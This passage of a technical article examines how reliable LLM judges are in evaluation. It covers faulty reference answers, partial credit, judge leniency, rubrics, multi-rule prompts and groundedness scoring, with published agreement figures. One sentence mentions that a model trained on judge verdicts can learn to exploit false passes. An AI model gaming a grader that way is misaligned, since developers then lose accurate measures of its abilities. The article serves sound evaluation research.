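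| Pass-or-fail LLM judge with references only | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

All the LLM grading used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the evidence and the procedure. FactForm's strict error was less than half the simpler judge's, but its lenient error was nearly three times as high. A developer measuring how much a model knows would probably accept that tradeoff, but one who uses the verdicts to train a model might not, because the model can learn to exploit false passes.

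### Wrong references

A wrong reference does more damage than an incomplete one because it also leads the judge to accept wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues had faculty members and graduate researchers check physics problems in their own subfields. For each failed answer, the physicists decided whether the model was wrong, the grader had misjudged a correct answer, or the question or reference was faulty.

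On the three benchmarks drawn from published exercises and exams, only 4 of 152 failures were attributed to the model. The causes of the rest varied with the grader. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use rule-based programs, and most of their false fails were correct answers in an unexpected form. UGPhysics uses an LLM judge as well as rules, and only 3 of its 22 cases were attributed to the grader, compared with 18 to the question or reference. An LLM judge can recognise that two formulas are equal, but that doesn't help if the reference formula is wrong.

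CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives the clearest estimate of how much faulty questions and reference answers affect a score. The physicists corrected 29 of the questions or their reference answers and removed one question. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same judge and grading prompt.

On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after an audit cut the number of questions from 202 to 116. The model gave about 96 correct answers per attempt before the audit and 91 after it, so the score rose because the audit removed questions, not because more answers were marked correct. The auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. They would have missed any faulty reference answer that agreed with the model's, and removing faulty questions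 only from among the failures raises the score. The faults they found may all be real, but 78.7% is probably higher than the model would score if someone checked every question with equal care.

Wrong references account for a larger share of fails as models improve, as do a judge's own false fails. Suppose that 3% of a benchmark's references are wrong, which is roughly SimpleQA's defect rate. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, about 3% of its fails will be correct answers that conflict with a wrong reference. If it answers 98% correctly, about 60% will be. At that level of accuracy, it makes more sense to check the reference after a fail than to conclude that the model made a mistake.

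### Partly correct answers

Many answers are partly correct. The reference answer to a question about a company's plans to cut emissions might list four measures, and a reply might give only three of them. The evaluator can fail the reply, pass it or give it a separate label, and each choice produces a different agreement rate.

*Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) used three labels for answers to questions about companies' sustainability reports. An answer was "correct" if it matched the reference apart from small differences in wording, "incomplete" if it was on the right track but lacked key details, and "incorrect" if it was false or off-topic. A person labelled 330 answers, and three versions of an LLM judge then labelled them too.

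| Judge | Agreement under the strict count | Agreement under the loose count |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the question | 165 (50.0%) | 272 (82.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the question | 179 (54.2%) | 280 (84.8%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the question | 227 (68.8%) | 277 (83.9%) |

The strict count includes an answer only if the judge and the person chose the same one of the three labels. The loose count first merges "incomplete" with "correct", so the judge and the person agree if both chose either of these labels, or if both chose "incorrect". Mankour and colleagues' own description could give the impression that the strict count covers only correct answers, but Claude's full results show that it covers matching labels of all three kinds:

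| | Judge: correct | Judge: incomplete | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 120 | 36 | 18 |
| Person: incomplete | 14 | 24 | 25 |
| Person: incorrect | 4 | 6 | 83 |

The strict count is the sum of the diagonal, 120 + 24 + 83 = 227. The loose count also includes the 36 and the 14, because both labels in those cells count as a pass under it, so the total is 227 + 36 + 14 = 277.

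The choice of count changes which judge looks best. The small Llama model, when given the question, is slightly ahead of Claude under the loose count but almost 15 points behind under the strict count. Llama tells useful answers from useless ones about as well as Claude does, but it is much worse at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

Mankour and colleagues' main result is the share of answers that are fully correct, and neither of the two counts above quite measures whether the judge and the person agree on which answers those are. If "incomplete" is treated as "incorrect", the judge and the person agree on 258 of 330 answers, or 78.2%. Claude failed 54 answers that the person marked correct and passed 18 that the person did not. It marked 41.8% of the answers correct, while the person marked 52.7% correct.

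"Incomplete" was the least reliable label. Claude agreed with the person on 24 of the 63 answers that the person called incomplete, compared with 120 of 174 correct ones and 83 of 93 incorrect ones. An incomplete answer can be mistaken for either a correct or an incorrect one, and it is hard to say how many details must be missing before a correct answer becomes incomplete. Judges of agents' tool calls have similar trouble with half-credit scores. Some of the disagreement may also come from the human labels, because only one person labelled each answer and it is not known how often two people would have agreed.

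If the retrieved facts don't settle the matter, FactForm gives a fixed score of 0.85 to an answer that is less specific than the reference and 0.6 to an answer that gives only some of the items requested. It then adjusts the score slightly for the judge's overall impression. Fixed scores make grading consistent, but the grader's designers chose them, and someone who needs the complete list might reasonably give an incomplete one no credit.

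### How the instruction decides the verdict

When there are only two labels, the prompt has to assign partly correct answers to one of them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, counted them as correct. They were testing whether models make more factual errors after training in a friendlier style. Because friendly answers tend to be wordy, they instructed GPT-4o to mark an answer as correct if "ANY part" of it contained information that aligned with the correct answer, and as incorrect only if it clearly matched a known wrong answer or directly contradicted the right one.

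Under this instruction, the reply "Malia" to the question about Barack Obama's two children should pass, because it is partly right and contains nothing wrong. It would not count as correct under the SimpleQA prompt or the one in *Cortex*. Even a judge that followed each prompt perfectly would therefore give different verdicts on the same reply.

The instruction also lets answers with false details pass. When asked which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in, one of the friendly models in the study correctly named Algeria but added that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Algeria. Since the birthplace is right and the invented detail doesn't contradict it, the answer should pass. That is sensible if the aim is to test whether the model knows the country, but the resulting error rate is a poor measure of how many false statements the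 answers contain.

The two halves of the instruction can also conflict. If a reply names both the right footballer and the wrong one, it partly aligns with the correct answer and partly matches a wrong answer. The prompt gives neither half priority, so the judge has to choose.

Two of the researchers graded 235 answers using the same criteria as the judge, GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 95.7% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%. These figures measure how well GPT-4o applied the lenient rule, but not whether the rule is a good one. The leniency matters less for the study's main purpose, which was to compare the friendly models with the original ones, because the researchers graded both by the same rule.

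### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges are much more lenient than people even when the prompt doesn't require it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* describes an extreme case, in which three models each drafted a legal judgment for the written part of the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The official committee graded the drafts out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then graded them using criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

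| Author of the draft | Committee | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 77 |

The committee failed all three drafts, while GPT-4o's scores would have passed them comfortably. The two gave nearly the same scores for language, which was worth only 10 points. For the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points, the committee gave every draft 0 and GPT-4o gave every draft 28. The drafts cited irrelevant provisions, some of which did not exist. They also looked professional, and the committee admitted that its own first impression had been too favourable. It corrected that impression by reading more closely, but GPT-4o's scores apparently still reflected the drafts' professional appearance.

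Three drafts are a small sample, and GPT-4o was already an old model, but a recent and much stronger judge, GPT-5.4, showed a milder version of the same pattern. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions for correctness, from 0 to 2. The people averaged 1.240 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.442. GPT-5.4's scores were much closer to the people's on whether the university's documents supported the answers.

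The judge's correctness score matched the median human score for only 18 of the 43 answers. The weighted kappa was 0.144, barely better than chance, while pairs of people averaged 0.60. Farinas and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-performing version of the chatbot, which used the same model uncompressed. Exact agreement rose to 30 of 43 and kappa to 0.463.

In both studies, the judge overrated the worst answers most. GPT-4o added 51 points to the best exam draft and 77 to the worst, which reduced the gap between them from 29 points to 3. GPT-5.4 overrated the weaker version of a chatbot by 0.20 points but was close to the people's average for the better one, so the average rating rose by 0.19 between the two versions when people judged them and by only about 0.04 when GPT-5.4 did. Subtracting a constant can't correct this leniency, because it grows as quality falls and so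 shrinks the differences that the evaluation is supposed to measure.

Other judges tend to be too strict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter than the human grader in 79 of their 103 disagreements over the climate answers. Feng and colleagues' reference-only judge made 13 times as many false fails as false passes, and the fire-safety judge was also much too strict. All three compared the reply with a definite reference answer, so they could treat any difference in content as a reason to fail it. The Polish judge instead awarded points for qualities such as factual analysis and the use of law, and fluent writing can make an answer seem better on all of them. This difference in grading method may explain part of the contrast, but the studies also differ in their models, subjects and languages.

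### Rubrics

A rubric replaces a general question, such as whether an answer is good enough, with written criteria. Some rubrics describe what each score means. Others divide the task into items that the judge decides on separately.

Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, used the first kind to grade answers in a detective game. A typical question is how exactly a victim died, and an answer can get the poison right but not how it entered the body. An answer scored 0 if nothing was correct, 1 if some elements were correct, 2 if most were, and 3 if every element was present and correct. Five people and GPT-4.1 graded a set of sample answers, and the researchers tried five versions of GPT-4.1's prompt.

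The best version used a rubric that GPT-4.1 had written from the question, the model answer and some graded examples. The rubric defined each score for that question, gave sample answers for each, and explained how to grade partial answers and misspelled names. With it, the judge gave exactly the same score as a human grader 87.4% of the time, and two human graders matched each other 88.6% of the time. The difference is negligible, though it might have been slightly larger on new answers, because the researchers chose the best of five prompts using the same data.

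The detailed rubric helped only a little. A prompt with only the general marking scheme and graded examples reached 86.5%. Reordering the parts of that prompt lowered the score to 85.2%, about the same amount of change as adding the rubric made. The model answers list definite facts about a crime, which leaves less room for interpretation than a legal argument does.

*PaperBench* (2025), in which agents try to replicate published AI research, is an example of the second kind. No single reference answer could cover a whole codebase and its results. The rubric for each paper is a tree that divides the replication into ever smaller requirements, and the judge decides only whether each item at the end of a branch passes or fails. To check the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared five OpenAI models with the human grades, a test they call JudgeEval.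 They chose o3-mini as the most cost-effective judge, with an F1 score of 0.83 at a cost of $66 per paper. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a score of 0.83 still allows for many wrong decisions on individual items. JudgeEval covers only five papers, so it is weak evidence of how the judge would do on very different research.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. An item might require the reply to tell the user when to seek emergency care, and the judge, GPT-4.1, marks each item as met or not met. OpenAI checked the judge against physicians using a measure called macro F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that adopted the measure, explains how it works. The evaluator calculates F1 once for the items that were met and once for those that were not, then takes the plain average. If a is the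 number of items that both graders mark as met, d the number that both mark as not met, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement:

F1 (met) = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 (not met) = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Macro F1 = [F1 (met) + F1 (not met)] / 2

If physicians consider 70% of items met, a judge that marks every item as met agrees with them 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. Like kappa, macro F1 penalises a judge that always gives the more common verdict, but it doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict.

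GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is better than it looks beside the agreement rates for short answers, because physicians don't agree closely on these items either. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), their macro F1 with one another ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation, and they disagree in about 22.5% of cases. Neither the physicians' specialties nor differences in rubric design explained much of this disagreement.

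The paper argues that this disagreement limits the judge's score, and that the limit explains the 0.709 more than any weakness in the model does. There is a limit, but it is probably higher than 0.709. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of items, a judge that agreed with both of them on all the other items would still agree with one of them on each disputed item, and so would agree with each physician 88.75% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 therefore did about as well as another physician would, which is a useful result, but a better judge could score higher.

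*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, found a similar level of disagreement. Two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for whole conversations still differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. In a smaller check on the original English conversations, newer judges scored slightly below the physicians, with a macro F1 of about 0.67 compared with 0.73 between physicians.

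### How errors on single items add up

Judging one small item is easier than judging a whole answer, but a rubric has many items and therefore many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge is right about each item 95% of the time, and that its errors are independent of one another. The probability that it judges all ten items correctly is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With 20 items the probability falls to 36%. Even at 99% accuracy per item, the probability is only 90% for 10 items and 82% for 20.

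The effect of these errors on the result depends on how the evaluator combines the items. If an answer must meet every item to pass, the overall verdicts are very strict, even though the judge is equally likely to err in either direction on a single item. An answer that meets all ten items has a 40% chance of failing, because a single mistake by the judge is enough. An answer that misses exactly one item passes only if the judge wrongly marks that item as met and gets the other nine right, which happens about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁹).

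If the score is the number of items met, the errors partly cancel out. An answer that meets k of the ten items will on average receive:

0.95k + 0.05(10 − k) = 0.5 + 0.9k

On average, an answer that meets all ten criteria scores 9.5, one that meets five scores 5, and one that meets none scores 0.5. The judge scores good answers slightly too low and bad ones slightly too high, but this should not change the ranking of systems if each is scored on many answers.

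Errors on real rubrics are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads one paragraph may get every item about that paragraph wrong, and a judge swayed by good writing may be lenient on every item, as GPT-4o was with the Polish exam drafts. When errors cluster, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is higher than 60%, but the mistakes no longer cancel out within an answer. The agreement rate for single items therefore can't show how accurate the total score is, and an evaluator also has to check the totals against human totals.

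### One rule in a long list

A judge can go through a rubric one item at a time or receive the whole list in a single prompt, which takes much less compute. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that a judge does not treat every item the same way in both cases.

Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, checked 500 exchanges between users and AI systems against 57 rules. The rules were based on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge checked the exchanges once with the full list of rules in the prompt and once with a separate request for each rule. Depending on the judge, how often it found a violation differed between the two methods by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules. In almost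 all of these cases, the judge found fewer violations when the rule was part of the full list.

In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 considered this a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found no violation when the prompt contained all 57 rules. In another exchange that Liao and colleagues describe, a user who has been drinking asks about taking over from a drunker driver, and the AI urges the user to take the wheel. Gpt-oss-120b judged that this broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but judged it safe when it checked the full list.

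Many of the largest changes affected rules about style, such as being concise or warm, where a lenient reading does little harm. But all six judges were also more lenient on a rule that forbids a model from pursuing goals it was not given.

Liao and colleagues also measured how often the overall verdicts conflict. They coded a violation as 1, an unsure verdict as ½ and no violation as 0. Breaking one rule is enough to break the set, so the verdict on the full list should equal the highest verdict on any single rule:

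Y(full list) = max [Y(rule 1), Y(rule 2), …, Y(rule n)]

An exchange counts as inconsistent if the two sides differ. The share of inconsistent exchanges rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

Part of this increase comes from false alarms adding up across separate checks. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its checks on single rules, it will report at least one in 68% of harmless exchanges after checking 57 rules separately (1 − 0.98⁵⁷), compared with 4% after checking two. In those cases, the verdict on the full list could be the right one. The comparisons for individual rules are better evidence that judges become more lenient, because false alarms don't add up there. But the study measures consistency and has no human labels, so it doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient with the full list or too strict with a single rule.

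When a judge had to write down a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, its overall verdict almost always followed from that list. The inconsistency came from the verdicts on the list, which still differed from those the judge gave when it saw each rule alone. Requiring the list reduced inconsistency for three of the judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b, and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training a judge to make its verdict on the full set of rules match its verdicts on single rules worked better, and so did rewriting the rules to make clear how they interact. But if the judge is too strict on single rules, the training will teach it to be too strict on the full set as well.

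## Checking whether an answer is supported by its sources

A groundedness judge also works through a list, in this case the claims in the answer. It checks each claim only against the source text, so a false claim can pass. Suppose a company's revenue was 50 million euros, but its annual report misprints it as 40 million. An answer that repeats the misprint is grounded, and one that gives the correct figure is not.

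Developers use this check when a system is supposed to answer from particular documents, such as a contract or a university's rules. A high groundedness score doesn't show that those documents are accurate, so somebody has to check them separately.

### From claims to a score

The evaluator usually splits the answer into single claims, finds the passages that bear on each claim, decides whether they support it, and reports the share of claims that are supported. Two early tools for grading long answers, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), both split the text into "atomic" claims that each state one fact. Current software does the same. *Programmatic Evaluators*, the documentation for the data-labelling program Potato, describes a judge that lists the claims and marks each as supported or not. Potato keeps every verdict, so a person can correct one without regrading the whole answer.

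Suppose a museum's website contains these three passages:

- The museum opened in 1962 in a former railway station.
- The ship models are in the east wing, which the city added in 1998.
- City residents enter free on Sundays.

A chatbot answers: "The museum opened in 1962. Its ship models are in a wing added 36 years later. Entry is free on Sundays, and the café stays open until six."

| Claim | Relevant passages | Support | Credit |
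|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1962 | First | Full | 1 |
| The ship models are in a wing added 36 years after the opening | First and second | Full | 1 |
| Entry is free on Sundays | Third | Partial, because only city residents enter free | 0.5 |
| The café stays open until six | None | None | 0 |

Score = (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625

This score depends largely on the evaluator's choices. It is 0.5 if partial support gets no credit and 0.75 if it gets full credit. Some benchmarks pass an answer only if every claim is supported, so this answer would fail under that rule.

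The second claim needs both dates, so a judge that sees one passage at a time should find only partial support for it, which lowers the score to 0.5. The score also depends on how the evaluator splits the answer into claims. If the evaluator divides the second claim into the location of the models and the age of the wing, the same answer has five claims and scores 3.5 / 5 = 0.7.

Bad splitting can also make a claim impossible to check, such as "It was added 36 years later" without the sentence before it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found many such claims in existing test sets, including "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" is. When they had a language model read the claims without their documents, it rejected about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable. That share is probably too high, because they preferred losing good claims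 to keeping bad ones.

Potato limits the judge's output to 100 tokens (word fragments) by default. When an answer is long, this limit can cut off the list of claims, and the program then returns no score. If an evaluator leaves such answers out, the average will mainly reflect short answers.

### How the prompt changes the verdict

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The answering model must use only the document, even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. A response passes if the document supports every claim in it, except those that need no support, such as a greeting. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each graded all the responses, and the benchmark averaged their pass rates to limit the effect of any judge favouring its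 own answers.

To choose the prompts, Jacovi and colleagues compared seven of them with human labels on about 400 responses. Three of the results for GPT-4o show how much the prompt matters:

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 93.5% | 1.2% | 84.7% |
| A strict verdict on each sentence | 32.3% | 17.2% | 80.5% |
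| A verdict on each sentence, with a double-check | 17.7% | 39.2% | 64.0% |

With the first prompt, GPT-4o judged nearly every response to be grounded. Its accuracy was still the highest of the three, because roughly 85% of the responses were grounded. The strict prompt required the judge to quote an excerpt that fully supported each sentence, and allowed only trivial outside knowledge. Macro F1, which gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight, rose from 51.5 to 69.7 out of 100.

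The same prompt didn't suit every model. With the strict prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked 35% of the grounded responses as ungrounded, and it did better with a different prompt. An evaluator who changes the judge model therefore has to test the prompt again.

A team led by Tao, Das, Haas and Goldshtein did this for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judges in the benchmark's second version, which they describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). They had human ratings for 320 responses, and the precision and recall they report imply the following error rates:

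| Grader | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original prompt | 72% | 7% | 88% |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 32% | 27% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 51% | 17% | 77% |
| People | – | – | 79% |

The prompt revision, which the team describes as slight, turned GPT-5 from a lenient judge into a strict one. With the original prompt, GPT-5 would have overstated the share of grounded responses by almost 10 points, and with the revised one it understated that share by almost 15. The benchmark averages the two judges' pass rates, which here gives 70%, about 8 points below the human figure. Averaging did not correct the error because both judges passed fewer responses than people did, though it can help when one judge is strict and the other is lenient.

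Both judges reached a macro F1 of about 65 with the revised prompt, compared with 60 for GPT-4o on the same responses with the original prompt. That is a small improvement for a much stronger model. Judges that grade short answers against a reference agree with people far more closely.

A response can also be fully grounded because it says very little. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the response is only that the company "faced challenges". Both versions of the benchmark therefore have the judges check whether a response addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. In the first version, this check lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

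### GPT-4o and human assessors

The largest comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems searched a collection of web pages or received passages from it, then wrote answers that cited passages after each sentence. For *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and trained NIST assessors graded answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics. Each grader saw a sentence with the first passage it cited and rated the passage's support for it as full, partial or none.

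On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. In the last column below, full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5.

| Grader | Full | Partial | None | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST assessors | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 0.64 |

The two graders chose the same label for 56% of the 6,742 pairs. Correcting for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader used each label, yields an unweighted kappa of only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient overall and was especially unlikely to find no support at all.

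On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The assessors may have accepted its label when they were unsure, and the topics were different, so the increase doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate on those topics.

The assessors also made mistakes, so their labels are an imperfect ground truth. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues had another person regrade 537 of the pairs on which the assessors and GPT-4o disagreed. For disagreements from the first 22 topics, this person chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the assessor's 31%. If the new labels were right, along with every label GPT-4o and the assessors had agreed on, GPT-4o was correct on about 78% of the pairs and the assessors on about 70%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was more accurate, because it relies on one person's judgment.

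Llama 3.1 405B also regraded the 537 pairs, and it agreed with GPT-4o more strongly than the new human grader did. Its agreement is weaker evidence for GPT-4o's grades than the human's, because two language models can share the same bias. Both models labelled about half of these pairs as partial support, while the human grader labelled half of them as full support.

For ranking systems, the disagreements mattered less. TREC measures support in two ways:

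Weighted precision = total credit / number of citations judged

Weighted recall = total credit / number of sentences in the answer

If an answer has one sentence with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation, its precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The uncited sentence lowers only the recall. On both measures, GPT-4o's ranking of submissions had a Kendall's tau above 0.79 with the assessors' ranking. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4o and the assessors therefore put at least 89% of pairs of submissions in the same order.

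### An open reasoning model as the judge

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, for the 2025 track (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The requests were longer, and the assessors graded support on 17 of them. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model is a reliable substitute for assessors for ranking whole submissions, though the model and the assessors differed more on individual requests.

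Gpt-oss-120b gave a higher weighted recall than the human assessors did to every submission that both graded, by 2 to 31 points. The assessors gave one submission 0.48, which placed it 17th, while gpt-oss-120b gave it 0.79, which placed it 6th. The model can separate strong submissions from weak ones, but its scores shouldn't be compared with scores from human assessors, and a small gap between two submissions' scores may not reflect a real difference in quality.

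The submission that both the assessors and the model rated as best supported was also one of the least informative. The assessors gave it a weighted recall of 0.84 for support. On a partly different set of requests, they checked whether answers contained the facts they considered essential, and this submission fully covered only 6% of those facts, the lowest share among the 20 submissions checked. The submission that covered the most, 39%, had a weighted recall for support of only 0.36. A system can raise its support score by making fewer and safer claims, so evaluators also need to measure coverage.

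### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some disagreement between judges and human labels comes from errors in the labels. LLM-AggreFact, a common test for groundedness judges, combines 11 datasets of claims, source documents and labels. Tang and colleagues assembled it in 2024, when they introduced MiniCheck, a family of small models trained to check claims against documents. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 14,000 existing examples and 21,000 synthetic ones.

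Seo and colleagues looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. Four language models judged each claim, and when a verdict contradicted the label, three more LLM judges examined the explanation. People reviewed the 344 examples in which all three approved an explanation. They found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the models were clearly wrong on only 68.

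The mislabeled and ambiguous examples made up 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. They then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and tested other models on the remaining examples.

| Judge | Macro F1 before cleaning | Macro F1 after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
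| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 |

After the cleaning, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, behind o1 and both open reasoning models. The cleaning method probably exaggerates this drop. People reviewed only examples where a language model had contradicted the label, so every correction moved a label towards some model's verdict, and wrong labels that all the models agreed with were never reviewed. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to find the errors out of the ranking, but other large models are likely to share many of their verdicts, including mistaken ones.

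The same selection helps explain why o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. These examples were in the set because language models had disagreed with their labels, so a typical language model was bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues suggest another cause, that the original datasets handled ambiguous cases differently. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the low scores don't indicate poor judgement.

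Training on R1's reasoning improved Qwen2.5 by 1.7 points and Llama 3.3 by 3.6. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training, worked about as well. It raised Qwen2.5 from 81.2 to 83.9, GPT-4o from 83.3 to 87.3 and o1 from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. The examples also made o1 stricter on unclear cases. It had accepted more than 80% of the claims in every main category of ambiguity, but with the examples it accepted 53% to 60% in all of them except the numerical one. Examples seem to work better than a general instruction for showing a model how much support a claim needs.

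### Typical errors

Of the 68 clear mistakes that Seo and colleagues found, 47% involved missing a detail of the claim and 37% involved misreading the evidence. The rest were overgeneralisations and errors with numbers. GPT-4o made similar mistakes at TREC. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and rated the whole sentence as fully supported, and it treated police and security specialists as the same thing. It also tended to rate a sentence as partially supported when the passage only covered the same theme.

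Deciding how much a judge may infer is often hard. In one example from Seo and colleagues' collection, the document calls a football team "United" and the claim refers to the "Red Devils", a nickname of Manchester United. A reader who knows the nickname will accept the claim, but one who relies on the text alone may not. FACTS Grounding's strict prompt allows only trivial outside knowledge, but readers differ on what seems trivial.

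Even the reviewers of the TREC labels allowed a generous inference. One sentence said that some of Taylor Swift's partners had reportedly taken advantage of her naivety, but the cited passage described this in connection with only one partner. GPT-4o labeled the sentence partially supported, and Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues counted that as a mistake because they considered it fully supported. GPT-4o's label was at least defensible, since the passage doesn't support the claim about more than one partner.

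A judge, whether a person or a model, may also pass a claim it recognises as true without finding support for it in the source. One human assessor marked a sentence about one of Swift's relationships as fully supported, although the passage didn't mention that relationship. GPT-4o correctly found no support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on memory. Asking the judge to quote a supporting excerpt makes this error easier to catch, because a person can check whether the excerpt is in the source and covers the whole claim.

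Evidence is harder to find in long documents. The assessors sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of passages, even though these were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. GPT-4o appeared to do better when it received one cited passage at a time, though Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues describe this only as an informal observation. But a judge that never sees two passages together can't confirm a claim that depends on both.

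Claims that require combining facts are hard to check even when all the evidence is in the prompt. MiniCheck came within a few points of o1 on scientific claims. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, MiniCheck scored only about 60, while o1 with worked examples scored above 75. FACTS Grounding tests longer inputs, but its documents average 2,500 tokens, so its overall results are weak evidence of how well judges handle documents near the 32,000-token limit.

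### Equal averages and low agreement

A judge's average score can match the human average even when its scores for many individual answers differ from human scores. When Farinas and colleagues tested their student chatbot, the three human raters' groundedness scores averaged 1.632 out of 2 and GPT-5.4's averaged 1.667. Yet GPT-5.4 matched the median human score on only 28 of 39 answers, and the weighted kappa was 0.40.

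The following split is invented, but it has the same number of exact matches and gives the same kappa:

| | Judge: 2 | Judge: 1 | Judge: 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: 2 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 29 |
| People: 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| People: 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 5 | 4 | 39 |

In this table, the judge scores six answers too high, by 7 points in total, and five too low, by 6 points in total. These errors almost cancel out, so the judge awards 65 points overall and the people 64, and their averages differ by only 0.03.

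Kappa doesn't let opposite errors cancel. The weighted version gives full credit for an exact match and half credit when the scores are one point apart, as they are for nine answers here:

A = (28 + 9 × 0.5) / 39 = 0.833

Both graders give most answers a 2, so the weighted agreement expected by chance is high, at 0.724:

κ = (0.833 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) ≈ 0.40

The judge in this table would estimate the chatbot's average groundedness well but would often fail to identify which answers are ungrounded. People mark down ten answers. The judge marks down only five of those, plus four that people consider fully grounded.

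Difficult answers can't easily explain the low kappa in the real study, because the three people gave identical scores to 35 of the 39 answers and the average weighted kappa between pairs of them was 0.87. GPT-5.4 did no better on the uncompressed version of the chatbot, with 29 exact matches and a kappa of 0.39. The people also agreed less on that version. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, fell from 0.89 to 0.66, so harder cases may explain some of the disagreement there.

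The close averages may not hold for another system either, because they depend on the judge giving too much credit about as often as too little. At TREC, GPT-4o's errors were mostly on the generous side, and its average credit was 11 points above the assessors'.

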